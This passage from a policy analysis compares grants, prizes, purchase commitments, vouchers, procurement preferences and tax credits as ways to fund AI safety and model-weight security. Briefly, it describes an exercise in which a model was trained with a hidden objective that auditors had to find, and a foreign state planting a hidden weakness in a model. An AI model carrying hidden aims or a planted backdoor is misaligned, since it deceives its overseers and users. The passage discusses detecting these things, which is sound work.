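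Choosing projects by proposal takes applicants a lot of work. If each of the 800 applicants spent 15 hours on a short proposal and each of the 101 shortlisted spent another 120 hours on a full one, the proposals would have taken about 12 working years in total. Asking all 800 for full proposals would have taken four times as long. A developer claiming a tax credit needs accountants but doesn't have to compete with 12 other developers for each award.

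Grants also bring closer supervision than credits. Under *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the UK AI Security Institute pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on agreed milestones. A group that spends £40,000 a month must therefore find at least the first £40,000 itself, unless the Institute makes an exception. That can be difficult for a small charity, but it is much easier than waiting five years for a developer to earn enough profit to use a tax credit.

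AI developers help pay for the fund. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives OpenAI's contribution as £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. That is about 0.04 percent of what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also contribute. Each funder may score applications by its own criteria. A developer could use this to avoid funding research likely to embarrass it, though there is no evidence that any has.

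It is too early to judge the Alignment Project by its results. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends that projects last from 6 to 24 months, so many will run into 2027. The Institute had planned a second round for the summer of 2026, but its page *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. The Institute expects to offer other academic grants. A university can't easily hire researchers for five years on the chance of another round, whereas a developer could plan around a ten-year tax credit.

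The UK AI Security Institute's smaller Challenge Fund offers grants of £50,000 to £200,000. According to the Institute's *Grants* page, proposals should offer research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". No tax credit sets this condition so directly. However, every applicant has a reason to claim to meet it, and the Institute can't observe what would have happened without the grant. The condition should work best for academic theory, which few other funders are likely to support.

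### American programmes and private funds

The US government has no comparable fund for alignment. In 2023 the National Science Foundation awarded $10.9 million for research on safe AI systems through a programme it funded jointly with Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. Recent debate in Congress has mostly been about CAISI, the federal centre for AI standards.

CAISI received up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A bill that the House Science Committee approved in June would authorise $20 million a year until 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

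The committee also voted 29 to 0 for a permanent National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and students access to computing power and data. Shared computing can help university researchers study large models without working for a developer. But they can also use it to make models more capable, so the resource resembles a general research subsidy unless the government reserves part of it for safety.

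Private funders are at least as important as governments in this field. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research. Schmidt Sciences, founded by Wendy Schmidt and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, put $10 million into 27 projects. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with several charities in 2023, and together they promised it more than $10 million.

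Charitable grants are small compared with a developer's research budget, but they can pay for things that a developer won't. A university team with its own grant can publish a finding that a leading model deceives its users, while the same finding made inside a company has to pass the company's review before anyone outside sees it.

Public grants can also displace private funding. If the government gives a team $500,000 that a charity would otherwise have given, the team does the same research and the charity has $500,000 for something else. The grant is less wasteful if the charity spends that money on another safety project. A developer that would have funded the work may instead spend the freed money on capability research.

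### Grand challenges in Congress

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of a broad AI law on 4 June 2026. Section 422 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have the White House science office start a prize programme within a year of the law's passage. For each competition, the office would have to publish:

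- a specific problem;
- the measures of success and how judges will check them;
- the size of each award.

The draft suggests 14 priorities. They include explaining how AI systems work internally, finding ways to control and steer them, protecting them against foreign adversaries, and preventing misuse. Others have little to do with AI safety, such as better ship propulsion, wireless networks and the detection of smuggled fentanyl. The office "may" include any of these, so it could run the programme without offering any prizes for AI safety. The section also specifies no amount of money, and the programme would end five years after the law passed.

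A second provision, which may be more useful, would let the Commerce and Transportation Departments and the National Science Foundation run "challenge-based acquisitions", in which an agency sets a problem and buys from whoever solves it. That would give a winning safety tool its first customer. Each of these programmes would have to benefit American industry and competitiveness, and the research would have to take place in the United States.

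Congress has made little progress with the draft. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) describes the draft as a way to gather comments before a formal bill. Its supporters have since put forward parts of it separately. H.R. 9506, introduced on 29 June, would create an AI prize programme under the White House science office. LegiScan's *To amend the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2026) lists two Republican sponsors and a referral to the House Science Committee.

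In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced another part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, which would set rules on transparency, independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). As of December 2026, neither the full draft nor its prize programme appears to have become law.

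A rival bill, the AI Grand Challenges Act, does set minimum prizes. The National Science Foundation would run competitions worth at least $1 million each, with explainable AI among the possible topics. Companies could contribute money, but the Foundation could not consider their contributions when choosing winners (Office of Sen. Cory Booker, *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026*, 2026). FedScoop reports that an earlier version failed to advance in either chamber in 2024.

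A $1 million prize would attract university teams and small companies, which would also value the publicity. It would hardly affect a frontier developer. If a project costs $10 million and has a 40 percent chance of success, a $1 million prize adds $400,000 to its expected value, or 4 percent of the cost.

### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

Pneumococcal disease, a bacterial infection that causes pneumonia and meningitis, once killed hundreds of thousands of young children a year, most of them in poor countries. Vaccine makers had little reason to build factories for those countries. A maker has to recover what it spent on research and capacity as well as the cost of producing each dose (Snyder and Begor, 2011).

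An advance market commitment fixes the price before a company builds its factory, because a promise of future sales isn't enough by itself. Suppose a dose costs $2 to make, and the company needs another $1.50 per dose to pay for the factory. Once the factory exists, a large buyer can offer $2.10, and the company will accept because that is better than leaving the factory idle. A company that expects this won't build the factory.

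Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for the first such commitment, which they announced in 2007. It worked as follows:

1. The donors set a standard for the vaccine, including the strains it had to cover.
2. A company promised to supply a certain number of doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each.
3. It earned a share of the $1.5 billion in proportion to that promise, measured against a target of 200 million doses a year.
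4. The fund paid the share as a top-up of $3.50 a dose, so the company received $7 for its early doses until the share ran out.

In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each promised to supply 30 million doses a year, or 15 percent of the target. This entitled each company to $225 million, enough to top up the price of about 64 million of the 300 million doses it would supply over ten years. Each company's average price over that period would be at most $4.25 a dose. Gavi (the international vaccine alliance) and the countries themselves paid the basic price.

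The fund gave a larger share of its money to companies that promised to supply more vaccine. If it had instead paid extra for any dose from any factory, a company could have collected the top-up while building only a small plant and keeping vaccines scarce.

Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, report that the scheme produced three vaccines, which reached over 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. They compare the pneumococcal vaccine with one for rotavirus, which Gavi supported without an advance commitment. Pneumococcal coverage in the poorer countries caught up with the rest of the world about five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did. This is encouraging, but the two vaccines also differed in manufacturing problems and in how urgently countries wanted them. Kremer first proposed such commitments, so this favourable account comes from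 people with a stake in the idea.

It is more doubtful that the money sped up the vaccines' development. Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* lists faster development among the scheme's goals. But Pfizer's predecessor had sold an earlier version since 2000, and European regulators approved both companies' new vaccines in 2009, before either had signed a supply contract. The companies had developed them largely for rich countries, where they could charge far more. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, argued that the price was still too high and campaigned to cut it from about $10 per child to $5.

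The scheme is more likely to have affected the development of the third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, because that vaccine qualified only at the end of 2019. But it also had grant money from the Gates Foundation. There is therefore good evidence that a commitment can help expand the supply of a nearly finished product, but weak evidence that it can bring about a new invention.

A vaccine maker needs a new production line to serve another 30 million children, but a finished software tool costs almost nothing to copy. This difference is a problem for anyone who wants to adapt the vaccine scheme to AI safety. The closest AI equivalent to vaccine capacity is a supply of trained auditors or secure computing equipment.

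### Vouchers and subscriptions for neglected medicines

The US government has also rewarded drug companies with faster regulatory review rather than a higher price. Since 2007, a company that wins US approval for a drug against a neglected tropical disease has been able to earn a priority review voucher. The Food and Drug Administration then reviews a different drug for the voucher's holder in about six months instead of ten. Companies can sell the vouchers. The price is usually around $100 million, and was once $350 million, because four extra months of sales of a popular drug are worth that much.

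Priority review vouchers cost the Treasury very little, but they have not clearly produced more drugs. Congress extended them to rare childhood diseases in 2012. Hwang, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) found no change in how many drugs for these diseases entered or completed clinical trials, although more moved from phase 1 to phase 2. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2020 that the few existing studies had found little or no effect. All seven companies it interviewed said vouchers had influenced their decisions, but companies that hope for more vouchers have an incentive to say this.

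Some vouchers rewarded work that was already done. Novartis earned the first in 2009 for a malaria drug that other countries had used for years. Other vouchers probably made a difference. Medicines Development for Global Health, a small non-profit company, used the prospect of a voucher to raise money for moxidectin, a treatment for river blindness that large companies had little reason to finish.

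An AI voucher might promise a developer faster government approval or fewer checks for its next model. It would cost little, and a developer racing its competitors would value it highly. But it would reward safety work by reducing scrutiny or speeding up deployment elsewhere. Patients mostly benefit when a heart drug is reviewed faster, while releasing a more capable model sooner may add to the risk the voucher was meant to reduce.

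Antibiotics present a different difficulty because doctors should keep a new one in reserve so that bacteria don't become resistant to it. If the health service uses only 500 courses a year at £2,000 each, the company earns £1 million, and it earns even less if doctors prescribe the drug more sparingly. In 2022 NHS England therefore began to pay for two antibiotics by subscription. Shionogi and Pfizer could each receive up to £10 million a year for making a drug available, however little of it hospitals used. The UK has since moved to a permanent scheme with several payment levels.

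Both drugs were already on the market, so the trial showed that a health service can agree on a price for having antibiotics available, but not that the payments lead to new ones. Britain is a small part of the world market, so a company would need similar promises from other countries before it changed its research plans.

The subscription is still a useful model for AI safety services that are valuable because they are ready when needed. Suppose an independent team can test a new model for dangerous capabilities within a week. If developers pay it only per test, it may have to lay off staff in a quiet quarter, and it depends on them for its next contract. A government could instead pay it $5 million a year to remain available, whether it tests two models or ten. The team would have less reason to please developers and more reason to please the government.

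### What a buyer of AI safety would specify

A purchase commitment for AI safety needs a product that the buyer can describe before it exists. "Aligned AI" is too vague for a contract. A tool for auditors is more promising, and the terms for one that detects hidden aims in a model might be:

- **Accuracy.** The tool finds the aim in 90 percent of models that an independent team has secretly trained to have one, and raises a false alarm on at most 1 percent of other models.
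- **Range.** It works on models from at least three developers, including some released after the tool was finished.
- **Price.** The buyer pays $1 million for each of the first 50 audits and $200,000 for each later one.
- **Access.** Any qualified auditor can license the tool on the same terms.
- **Judgement.** A named body decides whether the tool passes, and the offer ends on a fixed date.

The limit on false alarms matters because hidden aims may be rare. If 10 in every 1,000 models had one, a tool that met these terms would correctly flag 9 of them and wrongly flag about 10 of the other 990. With a limit of 5 percent, it would wrongly flag about 50.

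Researchers at Anthropic tried a small version of this test in 2025. They trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data. Unlike a vaccine buyer, a buyer here would therefore need to specify what access developers must give. An objective planted on purpose may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

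The hardest term to write in a purchase commitment is the one that governs changes to the standard. The pneumococcal scheme could promise a price for ten years because the bacteria change slowly. A tool that works on this year's models may fail on next year's, so the buyer will want the right to raise the standard. But a company that has spent $30 million on a tool will worry that the buyer might raise the standard to avoid paying. One solution is to fix the standard for two years at a time and pay for any tool that meets it in that period. This makes the commitment more credible but shortens the time a company has to recover its costs.

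A purchase commitment would suit tools that are close to working, such as better auditing software or tamper-resistant hardware. It would do little for research on basic questions, such as how deception arises during training, because nobody can yet specify what would count as a satisfactory answer.

### Procurement preferences and shared licences

Governments already buy AI, and Arbel proposes an "AI Safety Charter" that would give developers that lead on safety priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances, simpler compliance and access to government data for safety research.

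A preference can be a strong incentive at little public cost. In 2025 the US defence department gave four AI developers contracts worth up to $200 million each. If a developer expects a 20 percent profit on a $200 million contract, and the Charter raises its chance of winning from 40 to 60 percent, the preference is worth $8 million to the developer, compared with $10 million from a 25 percent credit on a $40 million safety budget. If the safer supplier charges 3 percent more, the government pays an extra $6 million when that supplier wins.

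The preference gives no advantage once every bidder qualifies, and it does nothing for a developer that doesn't sell to the government. It also works only if the government wants safeguards. Arbel cites Anthropic's dispute with the defence department to show that federal purchasing matters even to leading developers. The dispute was over limits Anthropic had put on military uses of its models, so the government can also use its purchasing power to push a developer to remove restrictions. Simpler compliance, like a review voucher, has the drawback of rewarding safety by reducing oversight.

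Arbel also suggests a way to stop rivals from copying a safety method for free. A developer could patent the method but would have to license it to everyone at a fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory royalty, as companies often do with patents used in mobile phone standards.

In the earlier example of a $40 million safety method, the inventor loses $26 million, while each of the other four developers gains $14 million by copying it. A royalty of $6.5 million from each of the four would cover the inventor's loss without a subsidy and still leave each of them $7.5 million ahead. But Arbel suggests "modest" royalties, and if each developer paid $2 million, the inventor would still lose $18 million.

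A royalty high enough to pay for the research could also keep some developers from using the resulting method. A start-up that would save only $5 million by using it would refuse to pay $6.5 million, even though it could apply the method for $1 million and its customers would be safer. A royalty based on revenue would reduce this problem. A subsidy to the inventor in return for free use of the method would avoid it entirely, at public expense.

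Patents also have practical weaknesses here. American courts have denied protection to many software methods because they count as abstract ideas. An application often takes more than two years, and by then the method may be obsolete. The inventor would struggle to prove that a rival had used the method in a private training run. Licensing suits security hardware and auditing products better than training techniques, but even there it rewards the inventor only for what other developers gain, not for the benefit to the public.

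Arbel also proposes honours, including a presidential medal for safety research and a public leaderboard, arguing that companies can't reliably fake prestige. The evidence that honours improve safety is mixed. Arbel notes that workplaces in a federal safety recognition programme have injury rates about half their industry's average. But a workplace generally needs a good record to join, so the programme may recognise safe workplaces more than it creates them. Still, a medal costs almost nothing, and requiring winners to publish their methods would help other developers.

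### A $50 million budget for interpretability tools

Suppose a government has $50 million and wants a tool that lets outside auditors detect deception in any large model. Each serious attempt costs $10 million and has an independent 30 percent chance of success.

A 25 percent tax credit with a $50 million budget covers $200 million of interpretability spending. If the user-cost elasticity is 1, developers would have spent $150 million anyway, and the credit adds $50 million. At an elasticity of 0.5 it adds $27 million, and at 2 it adds $88 million. Developers choose the projects, and many will prefer tools for debugging their own products. If two fifths of the added $50 million goes to tools that auditors could use, that $20 million pays for two attempts. If each has a 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7², or 51 percent. The developer may still keep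 the tool private.

With a grant, the government pays five teams $10 million each and requires them to publish. The chance of at least one success is 83 percent, assuming that the government picks teams as good as those that would enter a contest and that the teams work as hard with the money already secure. If each team it picked had only a 20 percent chance, the overall chance would fall to 67 percent. It would fall to 66 percent if two of the original five would have found the money elsewhere.

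The government offers a $50 million prize for a tool that passes a test, and each team that passes has an equal chance of winning it. With three entrants, there is a 66 percent chance that someone wins, so each expects to receive about $11 million, slightly more than its costs. A fourth entrant would reduce this to $9.5 million, less than each team's costs, so only three enter. The government expects to pay $33 million and pays nothing if all three fail.

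The prize's apparent efficiency depends on the odds of success. If each attempt had a 15 percent chance of success, even a single entrant would expect only $7.5 million from the prize, so nobody would try. Five grants would still give a 56 percent chance of at least one working tool. Grants are therefore better for hard problems, though prizes are better when the government is bad at choosing teams.

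The government could also combine grants and prizes, as DARPA did. It could give four teams $5 million each and offer a $30 million prize. Each team would then risk $5 million of its own money for an expected $5.7 million in prize money.

| Use of the $50 million | Added attempts at a shared tool | Chance that at least one works | Expected public cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% credit, elasticity of 1 | 2 | 51% | $50 million |
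| Prize | 3 | 66% | $33 million |
| Half-grants and a smaller prize | 4 | 76% | $43 million |
| Full grants | 5 | 83% | $50 million |

The credit also pays for $30 million of other new interpretability work, which may be valuable. The case for the credit would be stronger if the government did not know which tool it wanted, because developers could then pursue whatever their own researchers thought most promising. Requiring developers to publish would make the credit more like a grant, but would deter some of them from claiming it.

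## Tax incentives for cybersecurity and the protection of model weights

Developers have a strong commercial reason to protect their model weights, which are among their most valuable property. But an attack can also harm other people. A thief can run the model without its safeguards, and an attacker can tamper with the model while the developer is still using it. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for a national AI security programme, gives the example of a foreign government that plants a hidden weakness in a model to exploit in a war. The weakness would not reduce the developer's profits in peacetime. Competition makes the problem worse, because a developer that spends heavily on security can fall behind rivals that don't.

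### The Gordon-Loeb model

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland published the standard model of security spending in 2002, and *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) discusses how companies can use it. Let *v* be the chance of a breach if the company spends nothing more on security, *L* its loss from a breach, and *S*(*z*, *v*) the chance of a breach if it spends *z*. The company's net gain from spending *z* is

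[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*.

It should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar:

−(∂*S*/∂*z*)*L* = 1.

Gordon and Loeb used two breach functions, *v*/(*αz* + 1)^*β* and *v*^(*αz* + 1), in which *α* and *β* describe how well the spending works. With either function, a company should never spend more than 1/*e*, or about 37 percent, of its expected loss *vL*. With the first, the maximum is 25 percent if *β* is 1 and 30 percent if *β* is 2, and it approaches 37 percent as *β* rises. The limit exists because very effective security takes little money and ineffective security isn't worth spending much on. The limit depends on the function, and Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that a company could be right to spend half of its expected loss under another function that met the same basic assumptions.

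Suppose a developer would lose $1 billion if someone stole its weights, and the chance of theft is 40 percent without further spending. The chance falls with spending according to the first function, with *β* equal to 1, and spending $100 million halves it. The developer then minimizes its total expected cost by spending $100 million. If a theft would also do $3 billion of harm to outsiders, counting that harm raises the best amount to $300 million.

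| | No subsidy | 25% credit | Best for society |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Security spending | $100 million | $131 million | $300 million |
| Chance of theft | 20% | 17.3% | 10% |
| Developer's expected loss | $200 million | $173 million | $100 million |
| Expected harm to outsiders | $600 million | $520 million | $300 million |
| Spending plus all expected harm | $900 million | $824 million | $700 million |

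The 25 percent credit costs the government about $33 million, of which $25 million pays for security that the developer would have bought anyway. For the developer to spend the full $300 million, the credit rate must equal the share of the total harm that falls on outsiders, which is 75 percent here. This rule holds for any smooth breach function. A 75 percent credit would cost the government $225 million.

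Nobody has good estimates of these quantities for model weights, so the example shows only how the calculation works. Tsoy notes that the formula for safety costs in the model of chatbot suppliers is identical to one of Gordon and Loeb's. Companies can learn from experience how often a chatbot gives bad advice, but they have much less evidence for estimating how an extra $10 million would affect the chance of theft by a foreign intelligence agency.

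### Tax breaks for ordinary cybersecurity

In February 2013, President Obama ordered the Treasury and the Departments of Commerce and Homeland Security to study incentives for owners of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and pipelines, to adopt a voluntary security framework. According to Hunton's *Obama Administration Releases Incentive Reports on Cybersecurity* (2013), the three reports together suggested eight kinds of incentive, including grants, insurance and limits on liability, but no tax breaks.

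The Department of Commerce's *Discussion of Recommendations to the President on Incentives for Critical Infrastructure Owners* explains why the department rejected tax incentives. Companies had suggested refundable credits, deductions for compliance costs, and lower capital gains tax for shareholders of participating companies, but they disagreed about which would work. Commerce doubted that research credits, which work over the long term, would persuade a company to join quickly. It also could not estimate the cost of the incentives without knowing how many companies would claim them.

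The Department of Homeland Security's report *Executive Order 13636* (2013) placed grants in its top tier for effectiveness and tax incentives in its second, and did not include tax incentives among the six options it recommended for further study. This was a qualitative assessment, made before the cybersecurity framework existed and before anyone could calculate the cost of adopting it.

In February 2015, White House cybersecurity coordinator Michael Daniel announced that the government would rely on the market instead of offering incentives, as DWT's *Farewell, Federal Cybersecurity Incentives?* (2015) reported. But the White House's *Strengthening Cyber Risk Management* (2015) still supported agencies' work on grants and on letting price-regulated companies recover their security costs from customers.

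Maryland introduced a tax credit for cybersecurity purchases in 2018. Businesses with fewer than 50 employees in the state can claim 50 percent of what they spend on cybersecurity from qualifying Maryland companies, up to $50,000 per buyer. *Evaluation of the Credit for the Purchase of Cybersecurity Technology or Services* (Hill, MacDonagh et al., 2023) found that 86 businesses had received a total of $2.1 million by June 2023. More than 100,000 firms in the state were small enough to qualify, so fewer than one in a thousand had used the credit. Almost half of the money went to customers of a single seller.

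In their evaluation, Hill and colleagues suggested several reasons for the low take-up. Some owners did not think they needed protection, or could not afford it even at half price. Others may not have heard of the credit or may have owed no tax for it to offset. Hill and colleagues advised legislators to consider ending the credit and to look at grants instead. They also warned that the credit probably rewarded purchases that businesses would have made anyway, because it covered all eligible spending and not just increases in spending. They inferred this from the credit's design and did not measure it, and they did not test whether buyers suffered fewer attacks.

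Maryland was still awarding only a little over $400,000 a year in tax credits in January 2026, about a tenth of the $4 million available, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Income Tax* (2026). A bill would make the credit refundable, admit larger buyers and raise the limit on each seller. The Maryland General Assembly's *Income Tax* (2026) records that the Senate passed the bill 41 to 0 in February, but shows no House vote by 7 April.

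Other incentives support security less directly. Maryland has a separate credit for investors in cybersecurity companies, which it extended to investors in other technology companies in 2021 (Maryland Department of Legislative Services, *Economic Development*, 2021). Oklahoma gives qualifying software and cybersecurity employees up to $2,200 a year. Australia offered smaller businesses an extra 20 percent deduction for digital spending, including cybersecurity, from March 2022 to June 2023. At a 25 percent tax rate, the deduction was worth 5 cents per dollar spent. Parliament passed the law only in the last weeks of that period, so until then businesses had to rely on the government's promise.

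Maryland's experience is weak evidence about frontier developers. A handful of large companies with tax departments would certainly know about a credit, so low take-up would be less of a problem, but the government paying for security they already wanted would be a bigger problem.

### RAND's five security levels

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the research institute RAND. Each level describes the attackers a developer should be able to keep out.

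| Level | Attackers | Approximate size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, with up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One expert for several weeks, with up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts for several months, with up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their ordinary operations | 100 experts for a year, with up to $10 million |
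| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 experts for years, with up to $1 billion |

The report identifies 38 distinct methods of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The methods include bribing an employee, finding a less secure copy of the weights, and picking up signals that leak from a machine. A developer that leaves just one of them unblocked may still lose its weights.

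Most public evidence about developers' security concerns what they have promised. When Nevo wrote in 2025, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had committed to no specific security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Anthropic said in May 2025 that its new protections should stop most criminal groups, but it excluded sophisticated insiders and the most capable states from that claim. Developers' actual security may be better or worse than their commitments require, and there appears to be no public ranking of it for 2026.

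According to Nevo, no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it at SL5. The rules for such a facility are still at an early stage. The first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) came out in May.

Cost estimates are also rough. Nevo expects full-scale SL5 facilities to require tens of billions of dollars, but does not separate the cost of security from that of an ordinary data centre. If security added $5 billion, then under the 37 percent limit a developer would pay for it only if its own expected loss were at least $13.6 billion. If the chance of theft were 20 percent, a theft would have to cost the developer at least $68 billion. Without a subsidy, a developer is therefore much more likely to pay for SL3 than for SL5.

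### Which security spending would qualify

The tax credit proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation includes security among its eight areas, but it would pay only for research. It would not cover most security work, which consists of buying equipment, employing guards and monitoring networks.

Suppose protecting a model's weights costs a developer $100 million a year:

- $45 million for equipment, such as separate networks and tamper-resistant hardware;
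- $30 million for guards, monitoring staff and background checks;
- $5 million for research on new protections;
- $20 million in lost work, because 1,000 researchers paid $500,000 each spend 4 percent of their time waiting for access.

A research credit would cover the $5 million. An investment credit like the one for chip plants could cover the $45 million of equipment. A broad security credit could cover everything except researchers' lost work, because no supplier bills for it.

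A tax credit that leaves out lost work would distort the choice between protections. A developer might get the same security from a $10 million monitoring system or from stricter access rules that cost $8 million in lost work. Without a subsidy, it would choose the rules. A 25 percent credit would cut the system's price to $7.5 million, so the developer would buy the more expensive protection and the government would pay $2.5 million towards it.

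A broad credit would also need a way to exclude ordinary purchases. Every data centre has locks, fences and cameras, and a developer could describe all of them as protection for its weights. Congress could instead pay a fixed amount for passing an inspection at SL3 or SL4. The developer would then have no reason to inflate its costs, and it could choose stricter access rules without losing the subsidy. But a fixed payment wouldn't encourage a developer to go beyond the level it has reached.

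### A credit, a standard or a government facility

Security levels also make it harder for a small credit to work. Suppose moving from SL3 to SL4 costs $300 million and cuts the chance of theft from 20 to 10 percent, while a partial upgrade doesn't reduce the risk at all. With the losses in the earlier example, the full upgrade reduces expected losses by $100 million for the developer and $300 million for outsiders. The upgrade is worthwhile for society, but a 25 percent credit still leaves the developer paying $225 million for a $100 million benefit. The developer will not upgrade unless the credit is above two thirds.

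A law requiring SL4 would achieve the upgrade without a subsidy. It would also remove much of the competitive disadvantage that discourages developers from upgrading alone, although foreign rivals might not have to comply. It would cover every developer, which matters if their models are similar and a thief needs only one of them. If three developers each have an independent 20 percent chance of theft, the chance that at least one loses its weights is 49 percent. If upgrading cuts a developer's risk to 10 percent, that chance falls to 35 percent when two of them upgrade and to 27 percent when all three do. A single holdout is even more dangerous if the attacker looks for the easiest target.

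A standard applies even where the cost is too high. If the upgrade cost one developer $600 million, the law would force it to spend $200 million more than the security was worth to everyone combined. With a 75 percent credit, the developer could decide for itself, and it would correctly refuse to pay its $150 million share. A standard could also become a list of measures that developers satisfy on paper while attackers find new methods.

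Government facilities suit the highest level better than either, because companies cannot buy everything SL5 requires. The government has kept some anti-tamper technology to itself, and a private security firm cannot legally reproduce everything a hostile intelligence agency might do. Nevo proposes that the government share more of this technology and have agencies such as the National Security Agency stage quarterly attacks on important AI systems. The government would start with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. It would own the full-scale facilities, and companies would help operate them, as they do at the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

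The pilot sites could also take in a model found to be dangerous only after training. Several developers could share the cost of one site, but a successful attack might expose all their models. Developers would also have to trust the government with their most valuable property. If the government charged them less than the market price for computing, it would also be subsidizing capability research.

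These methods can work together. Developers already have good reason to pay for protection against ordinary criminals. A standard can require the next level of protection, and the government can develop the tools for SL5 before anyone has to use them. A tax credit may be most useful as a temporary measure to help developers meet a new standard early.

### Copying a model without stealing it

Rivals may want the methods behind a model as well as its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) finds that these methods need their own protection, because an employee can reveal some of them in a short conversation, and identifies 44 ways to obtain them. Sytsma's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026) adds that reproducing a capability tends to cost less once someone has demonstrated it. If others could build an equally dangerous model within two years, securing the weights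 would prevent only the harm a thief could do before then.

A rival can also use distillation, in which it trains its own model on another model's outputs. It needs only access to the service, where it can send thousands of questions and collect the answers, so securing the weights does not prevent this. A developer can limit how much each customer asks, check who its customers are and look for suspicious patterns, but these measures have little to do with data centre security, so a credit for protecting weights might not cover them.

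Distillation also reduces the benefit of preventing theft. In the earlier example, suppose a thief who failed to get the weights would use distillation instead, and the copy would do 60 percent as much harm to outsiders as the stolen weights. Securing the weights would then prevent $1.2 billion of harm to outsiders instead of $3 billion. If the developer's own loss stayed the same, the best amount to spend on security would fall from $300 million to about $197 million, and the corrective credit would fall from 75 to 55 percent.

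## Why subsidies are easier to pass than taxes

In several of the cases above, a fee or a legal standard would protect the public at less cost to taxpayers than a credit. Supporters of a credit often reply that Congress would never pass the alternatives.

### Who gains and who pays

Suppose Congress gives five developers $500 million a year in safety credits. Each developer gains $100 million on average, while 150 million taxpayers lose about $3.33 each. A developer would spend millions lobbying for the credit, but few taxpayers would bother to oppose it. If Congress instead charged the five developers $500 million and shared the money among 340 million Americans, each person would gain about $1.47. The developers would fight the charge, and few people would defend it.

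In *When Ideology Trumps Economic Interests* (Social Europe, 2025), the economist Dani Rodrik describes how scholars usually explain which laws pass. In this account, a law does well if it benefits organised groups and spreads its costs thinly, and badly if it imposes large losses on powerful interests.

A tax credit also has an advantage over a grant because it can continue without an annual vote. Congress must vote every year on the budget of CAISI, the federal centre for AI standards, but the section 41 research credit has been permanent since 2015. The cost of a tax credit can also rise without a vote. American Action Forum's *Evaluating the IRA’s Clean Energy Tax Provisions* reports that the estimated ten-year cost of the 2022 clean-energy tax breaks grew to more than $870 billion, over twice the first estimate.

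Senate procedure can make subsidies easier to pass than regulation, though not easier than taxes. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to overcome determined opposition, but a simple majority can pass tax and spending measures through budget reconciliation. Accounting Today's *AI regulation ban tucked into GOP tax bill* explains that a provision must be mainly fiscal to qualify. A tax credit for model testing could meet that condition, as could a fee on developers, but a law requiring the tests probably could not.

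### What voters think of carbon taxes

Climate policy offers the most evidence because governments have tried both taxes and subsidies. *Public opinion about climate policies* (2022) lists several defeats for carbon taxes. Voters in Washington State rejected carbon pricing in 2016 and 2018, in 2013 Australians elected a government that had promised to repeal their carbon tax, and France dropped a fuel tax increase after the Yellow Vest protests.

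Surveys partly support the view that people prefer subsidies. YouGov questioned more than 22,000 people in 20 countries before the 2021 climate talks in Glasgow, and The Liberal Patriot's *Clean Energy Carrots > Carbon Tax Sticks* reports that they strongly favoured incentives over carbon taxes. Most were unwilling to pay for cleaner energy themselves.

A tax can win more support if its revenue is returned to people. *World Supports Carbon Tax Despite Pushback* (Hurwitz, 2025) describes a survey of 40,680 people in 20 countries that found strong support for a carbon tax whose revenue would go to people in poorer countries. The Daily Climate's summary, *Global support grows for carbon tax that also reduces poverty*, reports that about half of those surveyed in the United States were in favour, including 75 percent of Biden voters but only 26 percent of Trump voters, and that support may fall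 once people see the costs. A refund doesn't guarantee success at the polls, since the proposal that Washington State rejected in 2016 would have returned nearly all of its revenue through tax cuts.

*Fighting Climate Change* (Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) found that people's support for a climate policy depends on whether they believe it will reduce emissions and how they think it will affect poor households and their own. Videos explaining how the policies work increased support, but videos about the damage from climate change did not.

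These findings suggest that a fee on AI developers would face less public opposition than a carbon tax. Drivers see a fuel tax whenever they fill up, but few people would notice a fee paid by a handful of companies. The developers would still oppose it, although a refund can soften their opposition, as it did for Swedish power stations and paper mills.

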